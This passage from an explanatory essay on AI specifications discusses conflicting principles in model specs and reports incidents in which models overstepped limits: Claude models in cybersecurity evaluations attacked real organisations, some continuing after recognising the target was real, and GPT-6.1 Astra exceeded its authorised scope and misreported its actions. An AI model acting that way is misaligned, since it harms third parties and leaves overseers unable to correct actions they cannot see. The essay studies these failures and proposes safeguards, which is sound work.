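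A general principle such as "Check before you do something that can't be undone" applies to databases, emails and furnaces, including in cases nobody listed. It can also guide what the model writes in the interview summary. But general principles conflict, as helpfulness and caution did in five of the eight rows for the database, even though both belong in such a document.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for such conflicts by generating more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between two values and comparing the answers of twelve leading models. It found principles that contradict each other, wording that models interpret differently, and guidance too coarse to distinguish a good answer from a mediocre one. Where the models disagreed strongly, their answers broke the specification 5 to 13 times as often as elsewhere.

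*Mind the Gap* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the problem also appeared among models trained on the same specification. Differences between companies' models, by contrast, might reflect different training. The review adds that where principles conflict or are vague, the people and algorithms that rank a model's answers during training have to decide which principle takes priority. The resulting rule is in the training data, so someone reading the specification can't find it.

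The study used deliberately difficult scenarios, so it doesn't show how often ordinary requests run into these faults. It concentrated on the parts of the documents about a model's character, and its researchers suggest extending the method to safety. For tool use, developers could describe each row of the database table to several models many times and look for rows where the answers differ. Those rows need a clearer principle or an explicit rule.

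Using both kinds of specification makes sense because they fail in different situations. A policy can guarantee that no email leaves the company, even if an attacker has taken over the model. The document has to guide the model's choices among the actions the policy permits. The policy should therefore cover the few actions with severe consequences, such as deleting a live database, and its developers should test each rule on actions just inside and just outside its limit.

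### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Fortune (2026) covered the disclosure the next day.

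The models were doing *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which they have to break into a computer and retrieve hidden information, so they were supposed to attack the fictional target. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the exercises.

Six runs led to the three incidents:

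| Model | Runs | What it concluded about the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Eventually recognised a real company | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation | Continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | Recognised late in the run that the target was real | Stopped |

The Opus 4.7 runs did the most serious damage, according to Anthropic. They obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems ran within about an hour.

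The diagnosis used for the school buses also helps here. Mythos 5 had a sound rule and a false belief. It reasoned that its action would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it wasn't on the real internet, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. Opus 4.7 eventually reached the correct belief but continued anyway. In two of its runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic's later analysis gives this reason for every run that continued, although Anthropic's description of the incident mentions the reason for only two of the four.

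Anthropic concludes that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on how the model understands its situation. That describes Mythos 5's mistake well, but whether the company is harmed depends on the actual situation. The question left out was whether the target's owner had agreed to the attack. Asking whether a run was a test could not settle that, because every run was a test.

The prompt set no limits on where the models could look. Anthropic thinks the incidents might not have happened if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope. But in the Opus 4.7 incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, so permission to attack "the company" could have covered both. A list of exact machine addresses would have distinguished them, and a network that refused all other connections would have enforced the list even if the model was mistaken.

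Stopping when in doubt would also help. Under the earlier illustration, where a needless stop has a loss of 1 and real harm a loss of 1,000, a model should stop even if it estimates only a 1 per cent chance that the target is real.

Six runs in 141,006 doesn't show how rare this behaviour is. As with the school buses, a meaningful rate requires a count of all encounters with real systems, including those in which a model left the system alone. Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. The open connection supports that view, but in four runs the model continued after recognising that its target was real, which counts against it. Anthropic also notes that only the newest model stopped, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. When it published the account, it was discussing an independent review with METR,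 an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its authorised scope

Two months later, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), this was partly because the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks in internal tests without checking back. In some tests, it also failed to report accurately what it had done. Inaccurate reporting makes unauthorised actions worse, because users can't correct actions they don't know about.

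GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing demanding tasks alone and less inclined to be "lazy", according to reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. But the model sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it persist when it meets an obstacle.

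This is again the conflict between "be helpful" and "be careful". An agent that gives up at the first error message is useless, but one that gets round every obstacle will eventually get round a deliberate restriction. A test that counts only finished tasks gives the second agent a higher score. OpenAI had reported that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the next version reversed part of that progress.

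Developers could test an agent on two tasks that contain the same obstacle, allowing it to use an outside service in only one. In both tasks, the agent's report to the user should match the record of its tool calls.
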